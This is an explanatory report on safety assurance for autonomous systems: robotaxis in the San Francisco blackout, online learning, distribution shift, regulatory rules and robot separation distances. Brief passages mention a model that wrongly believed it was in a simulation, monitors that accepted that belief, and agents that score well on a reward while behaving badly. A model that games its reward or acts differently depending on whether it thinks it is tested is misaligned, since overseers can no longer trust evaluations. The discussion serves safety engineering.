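A safety case usually covers one product and describes the surrounding machines as they were when the developers tested that product. It can therefore miss the danger that Alexander and colleagues see when cars from rival manufacturers share a road. For example, two cautious cars could each wait for the other to move and block a junction that an ambulance needs.

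They compare this with flash crashes in financial markets, and cite a Bank for International Settlements report on the sudden fall of the pound on 7 October 2016. In a flash crash, simple trading programs can each follow a rule that looks sensible alone, such as selling when the price drops by a certain amount. One program's sale lowers the price, which triggers a sale by another, which lowers it further. Testing any one program against ordinary past prices might never reveal the danger, which comes from how the programs respond to each other.

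Testing every combination of vehicle models quickly becomes impractical. Ten manufacturers with one model each give 45 pairs to test, and whenever one manufacturer updates its software, nine pairs need testing again. These counts exclude groups of three or more and older software versions still on the road.

Alexander and colleagues consider a central authority that keeps a detailed simulation of all the autonomous systems in an area. The authority would have to show that the simulation was realistic enough, choose how many runs to do, and keep up with every update. It would also have to decide who must change when two products conflict. If the newcomer always has to adapt, the first company to market gets an advantage unrelated to safety.

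### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract reduces the need to test every combination of systems. It lists the conditions a system needs other systems to meet (its assumptions) and the conditions it must meet for them (its guarantees). A system meets its contract if its guarantees hold whenever its assumptions do. Two systems are compatible if the guarantees of each satisfy the assumptions of the other. Engineers can then check each system against its own contract and compare the contracts without having both systems in the same place.

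Take two cars, one behind the other, both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The maker of the front car guarantees that it never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The rear car assumes this, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 6 m/s². The distance a braking car covers is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, so:

- Front car: 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres
- Rear car: 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 43.3 metres

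The rear car therefore has to stay at least 18.3 metres behind. If an update gives the front car better brakes, which can slow it at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that kept the old gap is 5 metres too close. Neither car has malfunctioned, and the update may well have made the front car safer when considered alone. With a contract, the front car's maker would know that the update breaks a guarantee and which other makers to warn.

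Contracts can be circular. The front car may guarantee gentle braking only if the rear car keeps its distance, while the rear car guarantees to keep its distance only if the front car brakes gently. Taken carelessly, these contracts would allow both guarantees to fail, because each failure would excuse the other. The usual remedy is to reason forward in time. Both guarantees hold at the start, and each must hold at the next moment if the other has held up to now, so neither can be the first to fail.

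A guarantee is a claim, so it still needs evidence. Contracts also don't cover anyone who hasn't agreed to one, such as a pedestrian or a human driver who cuts into the 18-metre gap. They help only if the writer lists everything the system needs, including people and services that are easy to overlook.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for the answer.

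Individually, the cars did fairly well. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that from about 5 pm, requests for confirmation far exceeded their usual volume and answers took longer than normal. Some cars waited at dark intersections for answers, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

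Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car resumed driving by itself, and Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's records show 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In one, a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes these records as incomplete, since staff had more urgent work than recording such incidents.

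Each car's contract included the assumption that help would come quickly. This is reasonable as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 829 cars has an independent 1% chance of needing help in a given hour. About eight would need it in a typical hour, and more than twenty would need it in only about one hour in 7,000, so a team that can help twenty cars an hour would seem ample. In a blackout the chances are no longer independent, because hundreds of cars reach dark traffic signals on the same evening.

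The assumption had also become less safe as the fleet grew. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The requests made each car safer, but they also left the whole fleet dependent on one group of people.

The outage affected the backups too. Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 pm because some of its own facilities had lost power. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. This may have made it harder for cars to reach remote staff. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the same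 surge in requests had slowed the hotline.

Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

At a regulatory conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later. At the March hearing it still withheld the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, which an assessor would need to judge whether help could arrive in time.

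Waymo and the city also disagree about what the outage means for regulation. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking, since the cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of situations and improvements were under way. It has added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help. SFMTA argues that systemic risk rises with the number of vehicles, and wants companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow. The city has the better argument, because a high success rate per car is weak evidence about what happens when the failures come all at once.

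State regulators have responded only in part. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September in the same rulemaking, covers permits, exemptions and airports but has no section on emergency planning. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a new rule that penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The rule gives companies a reason to clear stalled cars faster, but it doesn't require them to show beforehand that they can.

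Waymo's improvements for blackouts don't cover every event that can stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks, and Waymo cars contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor about reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". In November, a storm flooded some streets, and several robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

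## Assuming the system does not learn in use

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data, so the writer of a safety case has to know when it stops learning. In offline learning, developers train and test a model, then deploy it with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed. In online learning, the system keeps adjusting its weights while in use, so the model may change from one day to the next.

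A system's training method doesn't determine whether it keeps learning in use. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program called an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. The agent can do this online, while in use, or do all its practising in a simulator and then stay fixed.

### What a fixed model adds to the argument

If the model does not change after testing, the test results apply to the system that people use. If the diagnostic network in the medical imaging example is wrong about 12 of 4,000 test images, the deployed network will be wrong about the same 12. Testers can repeat any odd result until they understand it, and after an accident, investigators can feed the recorded inputs to an identical copy.

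Offline learning can also produce harmful behaviour, but Alexander and colleagues observe that developers then have a chance to find and fix it before use, whereas an online learner can acquire it during use. They list harmful learning in online systems among the problems that may have no solution.

Some fixed models pick their answers at random from a probability distribution. In that case only the distribution is fixed, so testers have to estimate how often each answer comes up.

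This assumption is easier to check than most. Developers can compute a hash of the tested model's file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. They can then set the deployed system to start only if its own file gives the same code. Read-only storage prevents changes to the file between starts.

A system can change even when its model's weights are fixed. In medical imaging, for example, a routine that recalibrates the scanner overnight can change a diagnosis, and so can a new threshold for recommending treatment. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends strict control of changes to data, operating systems and third-party libraries as well as to the AI algorithm. A safety case that assumes only that "the model is fixed" does not cover these other changes.

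### A fixed model in a changing world

Fixing the model doesn't fix its inputs. Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for the correct answer, such as the right diagnosis. Testing measures how well the model does on one mixture of images and diagnoses, and the mixture in use can move away from it in three ways:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x), while the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, the hospital starts to scan children, whose images look unlike the adult images used in training.
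- Prior probability shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while the images that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, the hospital starts to screen people without symptoms, so a smaller share of patients have the disease.
- Concept shift is a change in the relationship between input and answer, P(y | x). For example, a clinical trial finds that small lesions heal by themselves, so an image that used to call for treatment now calls for the all-clear.

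A prior probability shift can do a lot of damage even when no single image looks unusual. Suppose the network recommends treatment for 95% of the patients who need it and 5% of those who don't. If 200 in every 1,000 patients need treatment, the network recommends it for 190 of them and for 40 others, so 83% of its recommendations are right. If only 10 in 1,000 need treatment, the network recommends it for about 10 patients who need it and about 50 who don't. About five in six of the patients who undergo the unpleasant treatment then don't need it, even though the network's error rates haven't changed since testing.

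*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of covariate shift from tests of a self-driving golf cart, whose neural network had learned to detect people, vehicles and other objects. In a test room, engineers placed a panel in front of the cart with a picture of the back of a car surrounded by a lot of white space. The network often classified the whole panel as a bed, and it classified some nearby equipment as a fridge. The engineers thought the most likely explanation was that the training images showed objects in different surroundings. Their fully virtual tests had not revealed the problem.

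Engineers can look for covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, without knowing any of the right answers. The other two shifts are harder to detect because someone has to find out the right answers. A doctor could check, say, one diagnosis in a hundred, but Alexander and colleagues point out that this treats the doctor as always correct. They also suggest longer studies, such as tracking how many patients with an all-clear later report symptoms. This could take years, and the network would keep making diagnoses in the meantime.

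### How evidence from use depends on the assumption

A long record without failures looks like good evidence of safety, and under some conditions it is possible to calculate how good. Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, the trials are independent, and n trials pass without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

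(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

So 3,000 correct diagnoses in a row support a bound of about one error in a thousand. Engineers call this the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, takes the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the figure to match. It reports that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. The same rule requires 1 to 1.5 billion miles at the rate Bloomfield and colleagues use, two to three deaths per billion miles. Even a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of covering the 275 million miles without a death.

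RAND concluded, in a passage Bloomfield and colleagues quote, that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough. Larger fleets would need less time. If 3,000 cars each drive 250 miles a day, they cover about 275 million miles in a year.

Updates are a more lasting obstacle, because the calculation requires the same p on every trial. If the company updates the software every month, no version drives more than about 23 million miles. Driving that distance without a death supports an upper bound of 13 deaths per 100 million miles, twelve times the human rate. The cars may well be much safer than that, but no single version drives far enough to show it.

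Alexander and colleagues conclude that any change to the system invalidates all of the mileage evidence, because that evidence has no structure. Nobody can split a total of miles into parts that support particular design features, so nobody can tell which part is still valid after a change. They add that most of the miles are uneventful, while the emergencies that matter most are rare in any record.

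A software update to a self-driving car probably doesn't invalidate all the miles driven before it. If the update changes only the colour of the dashboard, and the developers can show that it affects nothing else, the old miles still count. The developers need an argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one in the relevant respects. For conventional software, they can often trace which functions a change affects. But retraining a neural network may alter all its weights at once, and developers can't tell which behaviours changed by reading the weights.

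Developers can use regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests on the new version and comparing the results. This works only if the tests are repeatable. The golf cart's simulator could process only about 57 seconds of driving in a minute, and its timing varied from run to run. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that, in such a simulator, the update may not be the cause of a different result.

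Online learning can leave very little evidence about the safety of each version of a system. If a car updates itself after every trip, each version has a record of only one trip. If that trip has no failure, the upper bound on the chance of failure per trip, at 95% confidence, is still 95%.

### A safety argument for a system that keeps learning

The main safety reason to let a model learn in use is that a fixed one can't adapt when its inputs shift. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018), by John Bragg of the missile manufacturer MBDA and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, outlines a safety case for a system that learns in use. They argue that such a system might learn to reduce risks in ways its designers never thought of, and that very strict limits on learning could prevent it from finding the safest course of action.

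The writer of this safety case can't examine versions that don't exist yet. The argument therefore goes through the conditions that a changing system can be in, with a claim for each:

1. Safe configuration: the system is safe as it is now. Tests before use and checks during use can support this claim.
2. Safe reconfiguration: when a reward or penalty leads the system to change its behaviour, the change introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
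3. Safe transition: if the system can't reconfigure safely, it can get safely to a fail-safe state.
4. Fail-safe state: the system is safe in that state, although it may do less or nothing at all.

A robot that carries linen around a hospital might learn faster routes after its first version has passed every test. For example, it might learn that cutting the corner by the lifts saves four seconds. Before the new route takes effect, something has to establish that the robot won't run into people as they step out of the lifts. If nothing can, the robot has to stop somewhere harmless, without blocking the emergency entrance on the way there.

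The claims about configuration and reconfiguration work together like a proof by induction. If the first version is safe and every change preserves safety, then all later versions are safe. The reconfiguration claim is difficult to establish because it has to hold for every change. Suppose the robot updates itself nightly, and each update has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a hazard that nobody catches. After a year, the chance of at least one such hazard is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%.

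Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for these claims to later work, and the challenges they list suggest it will be hard to get. A safe transition depends on the system detecting danger early enough to respond. Accident statistics come too late for this, so engineers need leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before any harm. To choose good ones, engineers have to understand how the system behaves and how to constrain it, and both are difficult when the system learns. The robot could try new routes in a simulator first, so that its mistakes harm nobody, but an inaccurate simulator would give unreliable results.

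Some systems also have no obvious fail-safe state. The diagnostic network has no safe default answer, so it would have to pass the patient to a doctor. A car that hands control to its driver at high speed may create more risk than it removes. Bragg and Habli suggest the car might keep control until it has slowed down, although it would meanwhile be relying on behaviour that there is reason to reject.

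Alexander and colleagues also raise the possibility that the system could update its own safety case as it learns, which they call "highly contentious". If the system has learned something false about its surroundings, its updated safety case may contain the same error, just as some of Anthropic's monitors accepted a model's mistaken conclusion that it was in a simulation. A fixed, conventional guard avoids this problem, but Alexander and colleagues doubt that engineers can easily build one that gives strong guarantees and still leaves the system enough freedom to be useful.

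### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

More detailed methods exist for models that finish learning before use. One is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at York published in 2021. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. The method has six stages: setting the scope, turning the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of argument for the safety case. If the model fails a requirement, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

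Reinforcement learning doesn't fit AMLAS well, because an agent produces its own data by acting and observing what happens. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Like AMLAS, AMLAS-RL leads to the deployment of a trained model, so it doesn't cover learning in use.

Data management changes the most. AMLAS produces datasets at this stage, while AMLAS-RL produces three plans, one each for training, the developers' own tests, and verification by a separate team. The developers can't see the verification plan while they build the system. AMLAS-RL applies AMLAS's data standards to whatever generates the agent's experience, usually a simulator, which must reproduce real dynamics accurately and cover the conditions of use.

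The requirements also differ for an agent, because they have to describe whole sequences of actions. An engineer can often say whether a single output from a supervised model is right, but a single turn of a wheel is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. The error log kept after deployment has to record sequences for the same reason. Developers must also document the reward function, the formula that scores the agent's behaviour, because an agent can score well while behaving badly.

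Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal with energy to spare on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. It may hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. These targets are enough to illustrate the method but far too lenient for a real product.

The developers trained the vehicle and ran 1,000 trials with objects in random places. The verification team then ran 500 random trials of its own, plus 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from another 5,000 trials and used the model to calculate the same quantities.

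| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Start near obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails two of them when it starts near the obstacle, and they recommend revising the plans. This illustrates why a separate team should choose difficult cases. The weights were the same in every test, but a change in starting positions (a small covariate shift) turned a pass into a failure.

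The passes are weaker evidence than they look, though. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would reach the goal in at least 60.2% of 1,000 missions about 8% of the time, so the developers' result doesn't settle whether the rate is above 60%. The 57.6% success rate over 250 missions near the obstacle doesn't prove that the true rate there is below 60% either, since a vehicle that exactly met the target would do that badly about a quarter of the time. The requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 time steps, and an average of 15.9 is compatible with many missions above that limit, so the team should have reported how often the vehicle exceeded it.

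### Where regulators draw the line

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. It avoids "offline" and "online" because people might think they refer to an internet connection. Learned AI is static in its operating environment and can go through safety assurance before use. The designer may retrain it on data from service, but each new version has to go through assurance again, which limits how often it can be updated.

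A system that learns in operation keeps changing, so nobody can approve each version. The FAA suggests that assurance would have to address the learning process, and that new regulations might be needed, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. It treats this work as a lower priority. In 2024 it expected methods for assuring such systems to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, while methods for highly critical AI that does not learn in use might be possible in three to five years.

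The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told the trade publisher of Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed rules do not, for now, permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Models must learn offline, and updates must go through a controlled, documented process. Monitoring in service is meant to catch any drift in performance.

These rules are not yet in force. EASA published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported later in 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that reinforcement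 learning would follow. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance that does address reinforcement learning. Under its earlier guidance, EASA will at first keep even fixed supervised models out of the most critical functions.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires an independent body to assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer also has to set limits for safety functions, and neither the operator nor the machine may change the rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine may therefore learn, but only within those limits. It isn't obvious from the wording alone whether "self-evolving" also describes a model that learned offline and then stayed fixed, and a manufacturer would be wise to ask before assuming that it doesn't.

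The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them, and how they may affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. In Bragg and Habli's terms, the regulator has approved an argument for safe reconfiguration in advance, but only for the changes in the plan. This would suit a hospital that wants to retrain its diagnostic network for a new scanner, but it would do little for a system whose developers can't predict what it will learn.

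### Stored memory and text in context

These rules mostly assume that a system either learns or doesn't. AI agents built on language models are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed in use, but their behaviour depends on the text in their context, which includes their instructions, the documents they have opened and a record of their actions so far. Many also save notes and retrieve them in later tasks.

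The output of such a system is a function of the weights w, the accumulated text m and the new input x. Fixing w guarantees the same response to the same x only if m is the same too. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, for example, removing the earlier context made copies of Claude Mythos 5 much more likely to recognise a real system.

Testing can become much harder when a system's actions depend on its past. Imrie and colleagues distinguish policies (rules for choosing actions) that depend only on the current state from those that also use a limited part of the past or all of it. If there are 1,000 kinds of input, a policy that depends only on the current input has 1,000 cases to test, while one that also depends on the previous two has a billion. An agent that works for hours may depend on thousands of earlier steps, and no test team could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible histories.

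Whether this breaks the assumption depends on how long the text lasts. If the operator wipes everything at the end of each task, the agent starts every task in the same state. Testers can then treat a whole task as one trial, and the rule of three still works with n as the number of tasks. The test tasks have to be as long and varied as the real ones, so each trial takes a lot of resources.

If an agent's notes persist between tasks, what happens in one task can change what the agent does in a later one, so the tasks are no longer independent. Two copies with identical weights but different notes may also behave differently, so an analyst can't just add their records together. For the purposes of a safety case, this system learns in use. The FAA's definitions leave some room for dispute, since the model itself is static. But the FAA's roadmap bases the distinction on whether the designer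 directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm adapts in the operational environment, and an agent that acts on its own saved notes seems closer to the latter.

A developer who wants to keep the assumption can remove the system's memory or make it read-only, with every note approved and tested like any other part of the software. Otherwise, each note the system saves slightly reconfigures it, and the safety case must include an argument that the change is safe. Comparing hashes of the model file won't detect these changes, because the file stays the same. The operator would have to compare the stored notes with those present during testing.

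## Assuming where people are

The third common assumption is that people are absent or at a known distance. Each version of this assumption that allows people closer adds hazards to the safety case and calls for different evidence.

| What the safety case assumes | Hazards it has to cover | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier keeps people out | Someone is still inside at restart, or props the gate open | Tests of the gate switch, a search before each restart |
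| People may enter | The robot detects someone too late, or stops too slowly | Measured stopping times, a survey of what the sensors can't see |
| People work alongside the robot | The robot hits someone, or traps a hand against a table | Force and pressure measurements for each likely contact |
| The public is present | All of these, plus people who run, climb or have never seen the robot before | Observation of real visitors, tests that don't rely on training |

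With a barrier, the safety system only has to detect whether the gate is shut. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues point out in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* that when a robot works among people, its sensors have to track every person in the area, early enough for the robot to react fully. A stack of pallets can hide someone from the sensors even if that person has done nothing wrong.

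ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the main international standard for industrial robots, assumes a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, and where the people allowed in are working adults. It doesn't cover robots that the public can reach. A factory that otherwise follows the standard would therefore fall outside its scope if it let families walk among the running robots on an open day.

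Operators cannot control who comes near a robot outdoors. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. One group discussed a robot that inspects the ground beside railway lines and concluded that it has to account for trespassers, whom human-operated systems can often manage better. Another workshop example was a robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material. Its charging station is outside the room, so an assumption that nobody is near the robot could hold during the inspection but fail on the way to the charger.

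### How far away a person has to be

If people may enter while a robot is running, the robot has to stop before they reach it. The usual way to calculate the distance this requires comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 absorbed this specification and put the distance formulas in a binding annex.

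Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, explain each term. With constant speeds, the minimum distance S is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + D + A

The first term is the distance the person covers, at speed v_h, while the robot reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s). The second is the distance the robot covers, at speed v_r, before it starts to brake. D is the robot's stopping distance. A allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

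Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed that the specification uses. The robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The allowances come to 0.2 metres:

S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

The person's own movement accounts for 0.8 of the 1.3 metres. If the person runs at 3 m/s, that part rises to 1.5 metres and the total to 2.0. If the robot brakes steadily in a cell set up for 1.3 metres, the runner would reach it about a third of a second after crossing the line, while it was still moving at roughly 0.4 m/s.

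ISO 13855, the 2024 ISO standard on positioning safeguards, excludes running, jumping and falling. ISO describes the walking and reaching speeds in it as time-tested. Those speeds are reasonable for trained staff on an ordinary day, but a fire alarm could change how everyone in the building moves. The standard also covers only people aged 14 and over, so a site that admits younger children needs a separate analysis. Designing for people who run is possible but takes more space. Increasing the radius of a circular zone from 1.3 to 2.0 metres makes its area 2.4 times as large.

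A robot can also slow down as people approach. At 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes, the robot in the example would stop in 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres, and the required distance for a walker would fall to 0.78 metres. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two zones. The robot starts to slow when someone enters the outer warning field, and stops when they enter the inner protective field. Between the two boundaries, its speed falls in proportion to the person's distance, so it moves at half speed when they are halfway.

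On a crowded factory floor, these distances can extend the monitored area into a walkway, where every passer-by interrupts the work. Engineers have looked for ways to reduce these interruptions, but each adds an assumption. The 2026 proposal records where people go and uses the record to suggest new zones. This assumes that people will keep using the same routes, which could change if someone moved the coffee machine. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute needless stops to the assumption that people move at a constant speed. They use a person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person will get while the robot stops. This can detect someone breaking into a run, but it can't predict whether someone will later decide to speed up or turn.

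Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter safety distance for objects that aren't human, such as delivery vehicles, which existing systems treat as people. They tested thermal cameras, which could detect a person up to 4 metres away. If the system misclassifies a person as a vehicle, it applies the shorter distance to them. Clothing, helmets and masks hide body heat, so workers in full protective gear may be among the hardest people to recognise. A safety case that uses this method needs a claim about how often the method misses people, supported by tests on staff wearing their work gear.

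### Limiting force instead of distance

When people and robots handle the same parts, keeping them 1.3 metres apart isn't practical, so the alternative is to allow contact and limit how much it can hurt. Hartmann and colleagues describe two kinds of contact that the standard treats separately. In transient contact, the robot hits a body part that can recoil. In quasi-static contact, it traps the body part against something, so the pressure continues. An annex to ISO 10218-2 gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions, based on pain thresholds.

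*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The method treats the body region as a spring with stiffness k. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores energy of F²/2k, so this is the most energy that the collision may transfer. For a robot with effective mass m_r and a body region with effective mass m_h, the energy of the collision is ½μv², where v is the speed at which they meet and μ = m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h). Setting the two energies equal gives:

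v = F / √(μk)

With invented figures of 200 newtons for F, 20,000 newtons per metre for k, 10 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the body region, μ is 8 kg and the energy limit is 1 joule. The robot may then move at up to 0.5 m/s towards someone who is standing still. When someone runs into the robot at 3 m/s, the collision energy is about 36 joules even if the robot has stopped, so this method also depends on how people move.

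The speed limit is only a calculation, and the 2025 standard also requires measurements of the force and pressure in contact events. This gives the safety case direct evidence, but only for the tool and load that the testers used. ISO stresses that only an application can be collaborative, and it avoids the term "collaborative robot". One of its examples contrasts a robot carrying a box of paper tissues with one carrying a hot metal bolt, which is much smaller but can burn someone with a gentle touch.

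The two methods also work together. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite a design in which the robot slows as a person approaches, keeps working slowly at close range, and stops completely only on contact. In a safety case, the force limit could then support a backup claim for a walker the distance sensors miss. But the limit would have to hold at the robot's full speed, because the robot wouldn't slow down for someone it hadn't detected.

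### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power makes most factory machines safe because they stop and stay still. A humanoid robot has to balance, so cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The robot's safe state is to stand still, which requires working sensors, motors and balancing software.

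Ding and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, built a work cell around a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, which carried cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone crossed it, a safety controller sent a wireless command to stop. Established methods can assess the curtain and the controller, but not the last step, in which the robot's own software brings it to a balanced halt. In a conventional system that Siemens uses as a reference, two switches cut the power at this step, and they fail dangerously about 1.5 times per billion hours. The engineers have no such figure for the humanoid.

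Stopping the robot more abruptly may topple it. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first, so the mechanical stop took from 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, using the measured delay of the wireless link. But the link's timer allows up to 192 milliseconds before it forces a stop, which brings the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 metres of a workspace that measured 3 by 1.5 metres, and the robot may be walking towards them.

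The team also interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand every time. Twelve successes are still compatible with a 22% chance of falling at each stop, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The team still has to test the robot's reliability and its stopping distance at different speeds.

Force limits offer little protection when a robot falls, because gravity drives the fall and the motors may be unable to affect it. ISO 13855 doesn't cover falls due to gravity either. ISO has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, but Ding and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids yet existed. They recommend treating a fault in the balancing software as a fall hazard that needs physical protection. A cautious safety case would assume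 that the robot will sometimes fall and would keep people far enough away that it can't hit them when it does. That would remove much of the reason for building a robot that can work in spaces designed for people.

### Assuming that someone is near enough to take over

Some safety cases assume the opposite, that a person is close by, alert and able to take control. The two assumptions can conflict. An operator close enough to a robot arm to pull a jammed part free is also close enough to be hit by it. Moving the operator to a remote control room removes that hazard, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that it makes it harder to get the operator the right information in time.

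Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver may need around 35 seconds to stabilise the sideways control of an automated car after taking over. The figure matches the result of a simulator experiment they cite, *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014). Experienced drivers sat in a car that steered itself along a motorway at up to 70 mph. In one drive, the automation ran for six minutes at a time before switching off. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more.

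In both drives, the drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds after the automation switched off, then made a burst of them. Their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph covers more than a kilometre. The drivers steered better when the handover came at a fixed time. After the unpredictable handovers, their gaze continued to wander for up to 40 seconds.

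The result needs careful reading. It measures when steering became steady, and a driver may be able to brake for an obstacle well before that. The drivers had also used the simulator's automation in earlier studies, so they may have done better than a new owner would. (The sample size is slightly unclear. Of 46 people who finished, the paper reports results for 37, but it also says that 12 had missing data, which would leave 34.)

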